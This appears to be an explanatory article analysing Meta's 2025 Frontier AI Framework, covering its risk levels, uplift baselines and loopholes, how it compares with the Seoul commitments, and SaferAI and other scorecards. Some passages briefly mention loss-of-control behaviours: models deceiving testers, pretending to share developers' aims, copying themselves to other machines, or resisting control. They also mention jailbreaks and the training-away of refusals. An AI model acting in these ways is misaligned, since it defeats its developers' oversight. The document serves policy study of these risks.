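# Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025

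## The Seoul commitments and why Meta published a framework

Meta's Frontier AI Framework is a policy on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, published it on 3 February 2025, a week before the AI Action Summit opened in Paris. The framework classifies Meta's most capable future models as moderate, high or critical risk. Meta promised not to release a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk, and to stop developing a critical-risk model if it could find no adequate safeguard. The policy covers large-scale cyberattacks and fraud, and chemical and biological weapons.

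A few of Meta's competitors had made promises of this kind earlier, but it was more surprising coming from Meta, which gave its models away. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally sell access to models that stay on computers they control. Meta set itself apart in February 2023 with the Llama family of models, whose inner workings it let people download, as Fortune recounted in *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). By saying that some future model might be too dangerous to release, Meta admitted an exception to this practice. The Center for AI Policy, in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), called this a "refreshing concession" after Meta's long publicity campaign for open AI. The group, which argues for binding safety rules, also pointed out that Meta had not acted entirely of its own accord, because it had promised at a summit in Seoul nine months earlier to publish something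 like this.

### Open weights, frontier AI and safety frameworks

An AI model of this type consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A company that keeps the weights private offers the model over the internet, so every request passes through its machines. The company can then log or filter requests, block users, retrain the model to refuse newly discovered misuse, or shut the model down.

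A company that publishes a model's weights gives up those controls over every downloaded copy. People can run the model offline and train it further, sometimes in ways that undo the refusals the developer put in. If someone finds a dangerous use six months after release, the developer can take down its own download page but can't delete the copies other people have saved. Any check meant to prevent harm therefore has to come before publication. *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025), as held by the policy archive AGORA, lists better monitoring of open models after release among the problems Meta still had to research.

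Meta usually calls the practice "open source", though "open weights" is more exact, since a company can publish a model's parameters without publishing its training data. The framework distinguished three ways of giving access: closed deployment within Meta or in its products, limited release to a small set of trusted outside partners, and full release for open research and development, the only one of the three that can't be reversed.

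The Seoul signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Meta used nearly the same words for the scope of its framework, but applied it only to forthcoming models, which excluded the Llama models it had already released. The framework's glossary, however, defined frontier AI as models that *exceed* the most advanced ones, so a model that only matched the best would not be covered. When Meta replaced the document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026, the change log gave this narrower wording as the old definition. The difference matters because Meta publishes model weights, and a model no better than a competitor's closed one becomes much harder to control once anyone can download it.

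A safety framework is a company's published policy for finding, measuring and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable models. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and a first company tried it that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Such policies are mostly conditional. The company names abilities that would be dangerous in a model, tests for them, and says what security and safeguards it will add if it finds them, and in most cases when it will halt. People who disagree about how soon a dangerous model will arrive can therefore still agree on what to do if a test reveals one. By November 2025, at least twelve companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them that year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review that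 experts write for governments.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Meta was one of sixteen companies that initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted in May 2024. The UK government published the commitments on 21 May as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The other signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu. Four more companies joined later.

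The full text, which AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs. Paragraph I commits a company to assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it and how well the safeguards work.

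Under Paragraph II, each company sets thresholds in advance for when a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and monitors how close its models come to them. It should explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate. According to a note to the text, a threshold may be based on a model's abilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model is used, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed it.

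Under paragraph III, the company explains how it will choose and apply mitigations, meaning measures that lower risk, to keep its models within the thresholds. These include changes to a model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased weights. Paragraph IV covers a model that reaches a threshold anyway. The company may continue developing or deploying it only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no mitigation can achieve that, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model at all.

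That last undertaking is the strongest in the document, but each signatory sets its own thresholds, runs its own tests and decides how much risk remains. A company that set its thresholds high enough could comply with paragraph IV without ever withholding a model. The outside advice and the duty to explain the thresholds guard against this only indirectly.

The other four paragraphs cover maintenance and openness to scrutiny. Signatories commit to keep improving their methods (V) and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources (VI). They also agree to tell the public how they are implementing these commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit, and to share more detail privately with trusted parties such as their home governments (VII). Finally, they agree to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take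 part in judging the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it (VIII). On a literal reading, a company that involved no outsiders could satisfy paragraph VIII by saying so.

The Seoul commitments do not restrict open release as such. Their security clauses refer to "unreleased" weights, which leaves room for signatories that publish theirs. Meta could therefore sign without giving up its general practice of open release, but it committed to identifying the cases in which it would depart from that practice.

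Under the preamble, each company was to show how it had met the commitments by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), written just before the deadline, gives the summit's dates as 10 and 11 February 2025. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, issued as the Seoul summit closed, asked for frameworks from leading developers "unless they have already done so". Some signatories, including OpenAI in December 2023, had already published one, but Meta had not. The companies remained free to change their approach later, provided that they gave their reasons in public.

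The text describes the commitments as voluntary, names no body to check compliance and sets no penalty for a company that does nothing. Computer Weekly, in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, asked Britain's technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. The ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four leading developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. By April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report that the magazine cited.

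A signatory that published no framework risked mainly embarrassment. METR's public index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still listed six such signatories after the deadline, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. American law put no more pressure on Meta than the summit did. As the Center for AI Policy observed, nothing in the United States required the company to keep its own safety promises. But a draft code of practice under the European Union's AI Act would have committed companies that signed it to adopt a similar framework and make it available to the EU's AI Office.

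### Meta's case for openness

Meta announced the framework in a newsroom post, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), much of which defended open release. Meta argued that free access to otherwise expensive technology lets more people compete and build things, and that everyone benefits from the resulting products. It also wrote that "open sourcing AI is not optional" if the United States was to keep its lead in technology, economic growth and national security, and it presented a balanced approach to risk as a way to stay competitive.

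When Meta publishes weights with research papers and model cards (short technical descriptions of a model), outsiders can examine and test the model themselves. Meta's argument most directly related to safety was that it learns more about risk this way than it could alone, and that evaluation improves across the field. The framework treated openness as a form of transparency and said that Meta intended to keep releasing models openly, as it had done with AI research and models for over a decade.

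This is a good argument for ordinary faults, since developers can use what outsiders find in one model to improve the next. It is much weaker for the harms the framework addressed. By the time outside testers discover that an open model can help someone make a weapon, the model is already available to everyone, including the people they are worried about. Meta's procedure partly addressed this problem by placing the company's own tests before release, with outside experts "where appropriate", and by listing staged release among its possible safeguards. But a company with closed models can also do both.

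Meta also wrote in the framework that benefit to society was the reason to build advanced AI, and that it would consider benefits as well as risks when deciding how to develop and release any model below the critical level. It conceded that benefits are about as hard to quantify as risks and that some subjectivity is unavoidable.

By July 2025 the company's tone had changed. That month its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a post on "superintelligence" (AI that surpasses people in every area) that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, read this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back open release.

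### Publication, first reports and versions

Meta opened its newsroom post by linking the framework to the Seoul commitments. It then described how it would identify catastrophic outcomes, work out how people might misuse a model to cause them, and set thresholds. Meta wrote of keeping risks "within acceptable levels". It did not mention stopping development or refusing to release a model anywhere in the prose of the post.

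Journalists led with the prospect that Meta would hold back risky AI systems. Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* credited TechCrunch with spotting the document and contrasted Meta's new caution with its old motto, "move fast and break things". It also mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models had caused a stir in the preceding weeks and which seemed to have few safeguards. IoT World Today's *Meta Plans to Limit Release of Risky AI Systems* kept closer to the framework's text and explained the difference between high and critical risk. Both outlets quoted Meta's qualification that it would protect a critical-risk model against theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

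The deadline was a large part of why Meta published when it did. On the day of publication, Zach Stein-Perlman's post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* (2025) predicted that several more such documents would appear within a week, as companies tried to look as if they were meeting the Seoul commitments. Several did appear. An inventory in *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, dates a revised policy from Google DeepMind to 4 February, one from the Emirati company G42 to 6 February and one from Microsoft to 8 February.

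There is little sign that Meta ever published a Version 1.0 of the framework, although the available text is labelled "Version 1.1". Meta called the document its "first iteration", *Silent Revision* lists 1.1, dated 3 February, as the first of Meta's texts, and the passages that Stein-Perlman quoted that day match Version 1.1 almost word for word. *Silent Revision* separately lists a copy that Meta uploaded again on 28 March 2025 with the same version number and February date. Meta's change log has a single entry for 2025, "Initial version", and does not mention the March upload. If the wording changed in March, the Seoul commitments required Meta to explain the change publicly only if its approach had also changed, not if it had just corrected a typing error.

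## How the 2025 framework decided what could be built and released

Meta organised the framework around the disasters it wanted to prevent, whereas other developers more often set their limits by a model's abilities. Meta argued that the same ability can serve good or bad ends, so a limit based on ability alone would exaggerate the risk of some harmless models. It also expected a list of disasters to go out of date more slowly than a list of abilities. Three months later, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took a favourable view of this method. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes outcome-based thresholds as a way to link a model to the eventual harm, with levels that rise the more the model would help an attacker.

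### Which risks counted

Under the framework, whose text AGORA reproduces, a risk had to meet four criteria. It had to be plausible, meaning that Meta could trace a causal path to the disaster and describe at least one scenario along it that testers could simulate. It had to be catastrophic, with large, devastating and potentially irreversible effects. It had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could already cause it on that scale, with that level of skill or for that cost. Finally, the harm had to be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

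These criteria left out harms that build up slowly and dangers nobody yet knows how to simulate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study from the risk-management group SaferAI, pointed out that Meta gave no explicit reason for omitting nuclear and radiological weapons, persuasion or loss of control over AI systems. The Center for AI Policy found it strange that Meta considered only misuse by people, when experts expected AI agents, which act with little supervision, to be a major trend of 2025.

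Six catastrophic outcomes met the criteria. For each, Meta described one or two threat scenarios, which are ways someone could use a model to help cause the outcome. It also gave examples of enabling capabilities, which are the abilities a model would need for the scenario.

| Outcome | Threat scenario | Example of an enabling capability |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1: automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network | A model runs a whole attack, such as a ransom or the theft of company secrets, quickly or far below the black-market price | Solving complex hacking challenges as well as a professional |
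| Cyber 2: automated discovery and use of critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them | A model finds and exploits flaws that would take an expert team a month or more | Exploiting flaws in real, complex code |
| Cyber 3: widespread economic damage through long-running scams | A model automates a scam from winning the victim's trust to moving the money, far below the black-market price | Carrying out long tasks with many steps, using the web and other tools |
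| CB 1: spread of known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill | Small groups become able to do complex scientific and laboratory work | Graduate-level science, explained for non-experts |
| CB 2: spread of high-impact biological weapons, comparable to known agents, among highly skilled people | A well-resourced group becomes able to produce such a weapon | PhD-level proficiency in the relevant field |
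| CB 3: high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities | A group with extensive resources develops one meaningfully faster | PhD-level proficiency and use of biological design software |

Meta withheld the detailed steps of each scenario because it had not decided how to balance openness against security. It also stressed that the outcomes did not describe what its models could do at the time.

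In *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman thought the bar for the cyber outcomes was very high. The target in Cyber 1 was a network with every security update installed and a second identity check at login. A model that could break into hundreds of poorly defended hospitals but not such a network would not have met the description. In the 2026 replacement, Meta referred instead to security typical of the kind of environment being attacked.

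Meta reserved the right to remove an outcome that no longer met the criteria, so the "net new" criterion could also shorten the list over time. If some company's AI model made automated fraud cheap and common, fraud would stop being net new and Meta could drop it. The 2026 version avoids this by comparing with what people could do without general-purpose AI.

### From the first tests to a decision

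The procedure began before training, when Meta would compare the planned model with its own and other companies' models and choose a "reference class" of similar ones to track progress against. If it expected the new model to go significantly beyond the frontier, it would first hold a threat-modelling exercise, in which experts would work out how different attackers might use the model.

Meta first tested an early checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, for the abilities a scenario required. It called this an "absence validation test". If the model performed poorly, it couldn't carry out the scenario, and training could continue. If it performed well enough, Meta would test whether it could actually enable the scenario. These deeper tests could include red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of a model, and uplift studies, which compare people who have the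 model with people who do not.

The Center for AI Policy objected that the first tests checked whether "all" the enabling capabilities were present, so a model that helped with only one important step might escape some safeguards. This is a fair worry about the first tests, since a person or another program could supply whatever ability the model lacked. It is less convincing about the final classification, because Meta could rate a model as high risk just for improving performance on key tasks, and it planned to use uplift studies to tell high risk from moderate.

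Meta committed to testing models in a form suited to the planned release, with the tools and scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and act in several steps) that an attacker could find. It said it might also consider whether attackers could afford the attack or get the computing power, restricted materials and laboratories they needed. It added in a footnote that lack of money may become less of a barrier as training gets cheaper, and Stelling and colleagues counted this in its favour. But Meta set no timetable for testing, writing only that it "typically" repeated evaluations as a model neared the end of training.

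Experts from inside Meta and, where appropriate, outside it would weigh the evidence, and senior managers would approve the final judgement on uplift. No test score decided the outcome. Meta wrote that it could not define fixed figures for sufficient performance on enabling capabilities, and that the science of evaluation was too weak for "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift". Stelling and colleagues responded that Meta should still publish the tests and cut-offs it was currently using, set cautiously if necessary. Without them, an outsider who saw a model's results could not tell whether Meta should have rated it moderate or high.

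Once mitigations were in place, research or product teams would review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed. A leadership team would then ask for more testing or information, require further mitigations, or approve the release. Meta did not say who belonged to this team.

### The rules at each level

Meta could release a moderate-risk model, meaning one that gave no significant uplift towards any threat scenario. Security would depend on the release plan, and mitigations would depend on both the release plan and the test results.

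The framework classed a model as high-risk if it gave significant uplift, meaning that it greatly improved performance on key tasks or capabilities, but did not enable anyone to carry out a whole scenario. The rule for such a model was "Do not release". Meta would limit access to a core research team, protect the model against hacking and theft, and apply mitigations to reduce the risk to moderate. Development could continue in the meantime.

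The rule for critical risk was "Stop development". It applied if a model would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". Only a small number of experts would have access to the model, and Meta would protect it against theft as far as was feasible and commercially practicable. Strangely, the framework did not include that qualification for high-risk models.

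### How a stop could end

If a model appeared to uniquely enable a scenario, Meta would pause development and go through four steps:

1. Reduce the risk to moderate, as far as possible.
2. Hold a threat-modelling exercise to look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe.
3. If there are other barriers, add new threat scenarios to the framework, test the model again and reclassify it.
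4. If there are none, keep looking for mitigations and do not develop the model further until adequate ones exist.

Step 3 could lower a model's classification from critical risk to high risk because, Meta reasoned, a threat scenario is only one essential part of a long path to catastrophe. Suppose a model could guide an unskilled group through difficult laboratory work, but the group had no way to get the materials. The group still could not cause the catastrophe, and Meta would add getting the materials to the framework as another scenario.

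But this lets a company rewrite a test that its model has just failed. Under Meta's definitions, adding a scenario would not be enough to reclassify the model, because the model would still enable the original one, and enabling a single scenario "potentially sufficient" for catastrophe rules out a high rating. Meta would also have to decide that the original scenario was not sufficient after all. It would make that decision with the model already finished or half-finished, and would not need any outsider to agree.

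Two things limit the damage. Meta still could not release a model with a high rating, so the change would only allow it to resume development. The framework is also public, so readers could see that Meta had added a scenario, but not the details it withheld.

Stein-Perlman thought Meta could more easily avoid stopping development by narrowing the "proposed deployment context", or by pointing to safeguards aggressive enough to make the model safe enough but much less useful. For example, a model too dangerous to publish might be acceptable as a heavily filtered service on Meta's own computers. This would protect the public from misuse of the service, but development would continue and someone could still steal the weights.

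Even the pause in development is hard to take literally, because the glossary counts fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and evaluation as development. Meta would need evaluation to check a mitigation and might need fine-tuning to create one. Stelling and colleagues nevertheless considered the pause a clear commitment to stop if mitigations failed. They criticised Meta for not explaining how it would withdraw a model already in use, and thought this was probably because Meta releases its models openly.

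### Uplift depends on the comparison

The line between moderate and high risk depends on uplift, measured against a comparison group that uses "existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models", according to the glossary in AGORA's copy. Stein-Perlman called this a loophole because Meta could deploy its own model if an existing one was similarly dangerous in the form available to users.

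An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Researchers ask teams to attempt one stage of a scam, winning a simulated victim's trust and persuading them to make a fake investment. None of the teams can automate the movement of money, so none completes the full scenario. With Meta's new model, 60 of 100 teams complete this stage. The researchers then test three comparison groups of 100 teams each.

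| What the comparison group has | Its success rate | Uplift from the new model | Likely risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books and the internet, without AI | 10% | 50 percentage points | High |
| The same, plus a closed AI service that refuses most scam requests | 15% | 45 points | High |
| The same, plus a downloadable AI model with its refusals removed | 55% | 5 points | Moderate |

The new model is equally useful to a fraudster in every row, but Meta would withhold it in two cases and could release it in the third. The 5-point gap in the last result is also hard to distinguish from chance, because with groups of this size the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is about 7 points. The researchers would need roughly 1,500 teams in each group to detect a real 5-point difference four times out of five.

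Including existing AI in the baseline can reasonably be defended. If fraudsters can already download a model that is almost as good, withholding a new one prevents little fraud and denies everyone else its benefits. But the baseline rises with each release. Ten models in a row could each add 5 points, raising the success rate by 50 points in total, without any one of them showing significant uplift. Stelling and colleagues warned that companies that measure risk against their competitors could collectively weaken standards in this way.

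Other developers have the same difficulty. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that many companies rely on "marginal risk", the difference a model makes relative to a chosen baseline, but that they choose different baselines. It compares this approach with a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. In AI, however, the state of the art may be a competitor's model that no regulator approved.

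### "Uniquely enable" and the gap between levels

The critical level also depended on what already existed. The Center for AI Policy asked whether a model "uniquely" enables a scenario if another model could do so too, or if a small group of human experts could design the same weapon. Meta's glossary partly answers this by specifying that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this wording would keep Meta's model out of the critical category if a competitor's model were equally capable. Stelling and colleagues likewise criticised Meta for defining risk relative to existing capabilities instead of by absolute harm.

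In a comment on *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, the researcher Aidan O'Gara welcomed the policy as a "meaningfully stronger commitment" than he had expected, but doubted that high and critical risk really differed. Attackers have already made biological weapons, as the anthrax attacks showed. Any saving of time or money makes such an attack possible for someone with a tighter deadline or a smaller budget, and so "uniquely enables" it within those limits. On this argument, a model that gives uplift towards an attack that is already achievable must pose critical rather than high risk.

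O'Gara overstates his argument for scenarios that set their own conditions. The scam model in the example helps with one stage but can't complete the scheme, so "high" describes it well. His argument is stronger where Meta defined the scenario itself as a kind of uplift. In CB 3, a well-resourced group can "meaningfully accelerate" its work on a new weapon. If a model gives such a group significant uplift, the scenario has more or less happened already, so a high rating would hardly ever apply.

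A model could also fit none of the three risk levels. Suppose existing AI tools can complete an entire automated scam in 5% of attempts and Meta's new model can do it in 60%. The uplift is too large for moderate risk. The model doesn't meet the definition of high risk because it enables the full scenario, and it doesn't meet the definition of critical risk because the scenario already occurs without it. Although the definitions don't require it, treating the model as at least high risk would be sensible, and Meta's general statement that it would not release models with significant uplift supports this.

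A model that only matched its competitors might not go through the procedure at all, because the glossary's narrower definition of frontier AI excluded it. If Meta instead followed the scope's broader wording and tested the model, it might find that the model provided little uplift over competing models.

In April 2026, Meta made "substantially contribute" its main test and kept "uniquely enable" for only part of the critical level, which is the closest it has come to a reply.

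### Which safeguards survive an open release

Meta gave four examples of mitigations: fine-tuning; misuse filtering and response protocols; sanctions screening and "geogating" (blocking users by location); and staged release. Stein-Perlman found them "not promising, insofar as they're detailed". Stelling and colleagues noted that Meta did not link any of them to a particular risk level or say what the fine-tuning would be for.

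Some of these safeguards would hold up better than others once the weights were public. Refusals taught by fine-tuning stay in the downloaded copy, but users can train them away. Meta can publish a filter alongside the model, though whoever runs the copy decides whether to use it. Location blocks and sanctions checks work on Meta's download page, but they can't stop a permitted user from passing the file to someone else.

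Staged release is the most useful of the four for open weights because its benefits can last. If software makers get a model early and use it to find and fix flaws, the fixes remain after everyone else gets the model. A few months' head start offers much less protection against biological weapons.

It would therefore be difficult to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk and still publish its weights. This supports Stein-Perlman's overall interpretation that Meta would keep a dangerous model's weights private and, if it offered the model as an online service, make its safeguards reasonably hard to get around.

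Meta also promised to test its safeguards with red teaming and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. But Stelling and colleagues noticed that this promise covered only models Meta was not considering for external release, so it promised no equivalent test for models that strangers could download and retrain. The 2026 version extends the tests to open-weight models and includes attackers who train the model further.

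## How the framework compared with the Seoul commitments and with other companies' policies

Meta kept the part of its Seoul promise that had a deadline, which was to publish a framework. When Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI did their study, six of the twenty signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Twelve had published a framework, though xAI's was still a draft in March 2025, and METR noted similar documents from the remaining two, IBM and Samsung. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

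Publishing something adequate was harder. Measured against the eight paragraphs of the commitments, Meta's text is uneven.

### The 2025 text against the eight paragraphs

The quotations below come from AGORA's copy of the framework.

| Seoul commitment | Deciding words in Meta's framework | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | "an initial set of evaluations on a first checkpoint" | Fully |
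| II. Set thresholds with outside advice, reasons and examples, so that a breach is possible to assess | "not possible to define a fixed set of quantitative metrics" | Partly |
| III. Explain how mitigations and security will keep risk within the thresholds | "Implement mitigations to reduce risk to moderate levels" | Partly |
| IV. Set a procedure for models over a threshold; in the extreme, do not develop or deploy | "we will stop development"; "Do not release" | Fully |
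| V. Keep investing in these methods and monitor whether mitigations work | "more advanced methods for performing post-release monitoring" (as future research) | Partly |
| VI. Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | "a leadership team" | Partly |
| VII. Report publicly on implementation and tell governments more in private | "plan to continue sharing relevant information" | Partly |
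| VIII. Explain what part outsiders play in judging the risks, the framework and the company's adherence | "external subject matter experts where relevant" | Partly; nothing on adherence |

Paragraph I of the Seoul commitments was easy to satisfy. Meta planned to assess each model before, during and after training, taking into account its safeguards and how it would be released. Meta set no timetable for these assessments, but the commitment allows for that with the words "as appropriate".

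Meta did well on most of paragraph II. It gave reasons for its thresholds, described specific scenarios and wrote that "engagements with governments" had informed its threat modelling. But without published cut-offs, outsiders could not check whether a model had crossed a threshold. A lenient reader might still pass Meta on this point, because the commitments don't specify who should be able to make that assessment. The commitments also say that thresholds should align with international agreements. The body of Meta's text mentions none, which is odd in a policy on chemical and biological weapons.

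On paragraph III of the Seoul commitments, Meta listed some mitigations without explaining how it would choose among them. It promised "security protections to prevent hacking or exfiltration" for unreleased weights but did not specify any.

Meta's framework matches the Seoul commitments most closely on Paragraph IV, the most demanding of the eight. One possible mismatch is that the paragraph allows further development only if the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, whereas Meta let development of a high-risk model continue. Meta fell short if its high level counts as a threshold for intolerable risk, but complied if the critical level is the threshold for development and the high level is the threshold for release. The second reading fits the way Meta built its levels, so it seems fair to say that Meta fully met this commitment, although it kept the power to reclassify a model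 that had failed a test.

Meta had done real work under paragraph V, such as publishing CyberSecEval, a set of cybersecurity tests, for others to use. It also planned to observe models in use to judge whether its mitigations were adequate, but it was still looking for good ways to do this for open models.

Meta was weakest on the Seoul paragraphs that would let others hold it to account. It referred to "senior-level decision-makers" without giving their positions, and it promised no specific resources. It planned to keep publishing model cards and research papers, but did not commit to publishing a model's risk level or its reasons for releasing the model. It also did not promise to share with the US government the details it withheld from the public. Meta gave outsiders a role in assessing risks and said it would follow the views of academics, civil society and governments when it updated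 the framework. It did not say whether outsiders would check its compliance with the framework, though even a statement that none would could have satisfied paragraph VIII.

In its 2026 table of signatories, the Future of Life Institute describes Meta's framework as published and "substantially implemented". It gives Anthropic's framework the same description, citing Anthropic's own survey answer. Meta also answered the survey, so its status is probably self-reported too.

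### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues used a much stricter standard than the Seoul commitments. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores could run from 0%, for no mention of a practice, to 100%, for an exemplary treatment. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". The researchers assessed only the frameworks, not model cards, research papers or anything else the companies had published.

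Every company did badly by this standard. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati company G42 with 24% and Meta with 21%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the criteria does not fully explain the low scores.

The four dimensions count equally towards the total:

| Dimension | Meta | Median | Highest | Meta's place among the twelve |
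|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 3rd |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 2nd |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 7th |
| Risk governance | 15% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 9th |

Meta was strongest at describing dangers. It scored highest on risk modelling, with 41% to second-placed xAI's 31%, because it published threat scenarios and explained how it derived them. Meta also led with 75% for describing in words the outcomes it would not tolerate, though like every other company, it didn't state what probability of those outcomes it would accept.

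It was much weaker on preventing those outcomes. Meta scored 75% for stating how tightly it would restrict access at each risk level, but only 10% for the security measures themselves. Amazon, which described its security measures over nearly three pages and specified the encryption standards it used, scored 74% on them. In governance, Meta was one of eight companies that scored zero on whether they had a dedicated executive in charge of risk.

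Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI shared the top mark of 50% for a policy of halting development when safeguards fail. That mark is weak evidence of a strong policy, since xAI received it after writing only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. The scoring scale has no step between 50% and 75%, so the marks don't reflect the difference between Meta's plain promise to stop and xAI's hedged one. Stelling and colleagues marked Meta down because its promise depended on the "uniquely enable" test.

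They acknowledged limits in their method. A company may do more or less than it has written down. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share evaluation results. The criteria also reward a company for making a commitment, not for how good it is, so a company could score well with a clear threshold that is far too high. Scoring involved judgement, although two other researchers reviewed every score. SaferAI also disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, which ranked one place above Meta's.

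Small differences in the ranking mean little. Meta finished one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, which scored 20%, but Google DeepMind would lead by about 22% to 21% if risk treatment counted twice as much as each of the other dimensions. All the scores are for the companies' 2025 frameworks. SaferAI's assessment closed before Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and Meta replaced its own in April.

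### What other frameworks covered

In March 2025, METR compared the same twelve companies' policies without grading them. It looked for nine common elements, including thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development. Meta's framework had eight, lacking only a schedule for evaluations. Amazon's also had eight, while those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, G42 and Microsoft had all nine. Stelling and colleagues credited Naver, a South Korean company, for its schedule, which promised tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold.

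Meta's framework differed more from the other policies in the risks it covered. Seven of the twelve policies covered nuclear and radiological weapons, which Meta's did not, and OpenAI and Nvidia included persuasion. Meta's most important omission was loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. Eight companies covered this or something close to it, while METR's table showed nothing comparable for Meta, G42, Cohere and Nvidia. Google DeepMind, for example, planned to watch for models that pretend to share their developers' aims. Magic, an American start-up, included models that copy themselves to other computers and keep themselves running. Several companies had thresholds for AI that automates AI research, which could make AI abilities grow faster than people can respond.

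Meta's framework addressed loss of control only indirectly. According to AGORA's copy, Meta planned to account for deception by a model during tests and for automated AI research that might make a model more capable, but it treated both as complications in measuring misuse. Its threat scenarios all assumed a person or group who wanted to cause harm. A model that escapes its developers' control may have no such person behind it, so it did not fit easily into the framework.

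Meta argued that its short list let it deal with the most urgent dangers first, instead of spreading effort over "a wide range of theoretical risks". The Seoul commitments permitted this, since they let each company decide which severe risks to cover. The other companies' plans were also less developed than their lists of risks suggest. For safeguards against loss of control, Stelling and colleagues found a median score of 6% and a best score of 30%, and most companies described research they hoped to do. Even so, listing a risk gives a company a reason to test for it. Under Meta's 2025 rules, a model could have shown alarming signs of resisting control without reaching any threshold, as long as it gave no significant help to an attacker.

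### Why the scorecards disagree

Meta did much worse in assessments that looked beyond its framework. One was AI Lab Watch, a website where Stein-Perlman (2025) listed actions that companies could take to improve safety and collected public information on what they had done. He gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%. On planning for the early arrival of dangerous abilities, Google DeepMind had 26% in July 2025, while Meta and OpenAI had zero. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he mostly saw the site as "a collection of information", though he thought its scores were better than any substitute. He stopped maintaining it in September 2025, so his score for Meta does not cover the 2026 framework.

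The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes a broader comparison, the AI Safety Index. A panel of experts grades companies in six domains, including safety frameworks, and the institute averages the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* reported the results of the first edition, which came out before Meta had a framework. The institute published the next two editions in 2025, as *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*.

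| Edition | Meta overall | Place | Meta's grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | F (0.65) | last of 6 | F |
| July 2025 | D (1.06) | 5th of 7 | D+ |
| December 2025 | D (1.10) | 6th of 8 | D+ |
| July 2026 | D+ (1.32) | 4th of 9 | C- |

Much of the first improvement in the last column probably came from having a framework at all, since Zhipu and DeepSeek, the two companies without one in July 2025, both received an F.

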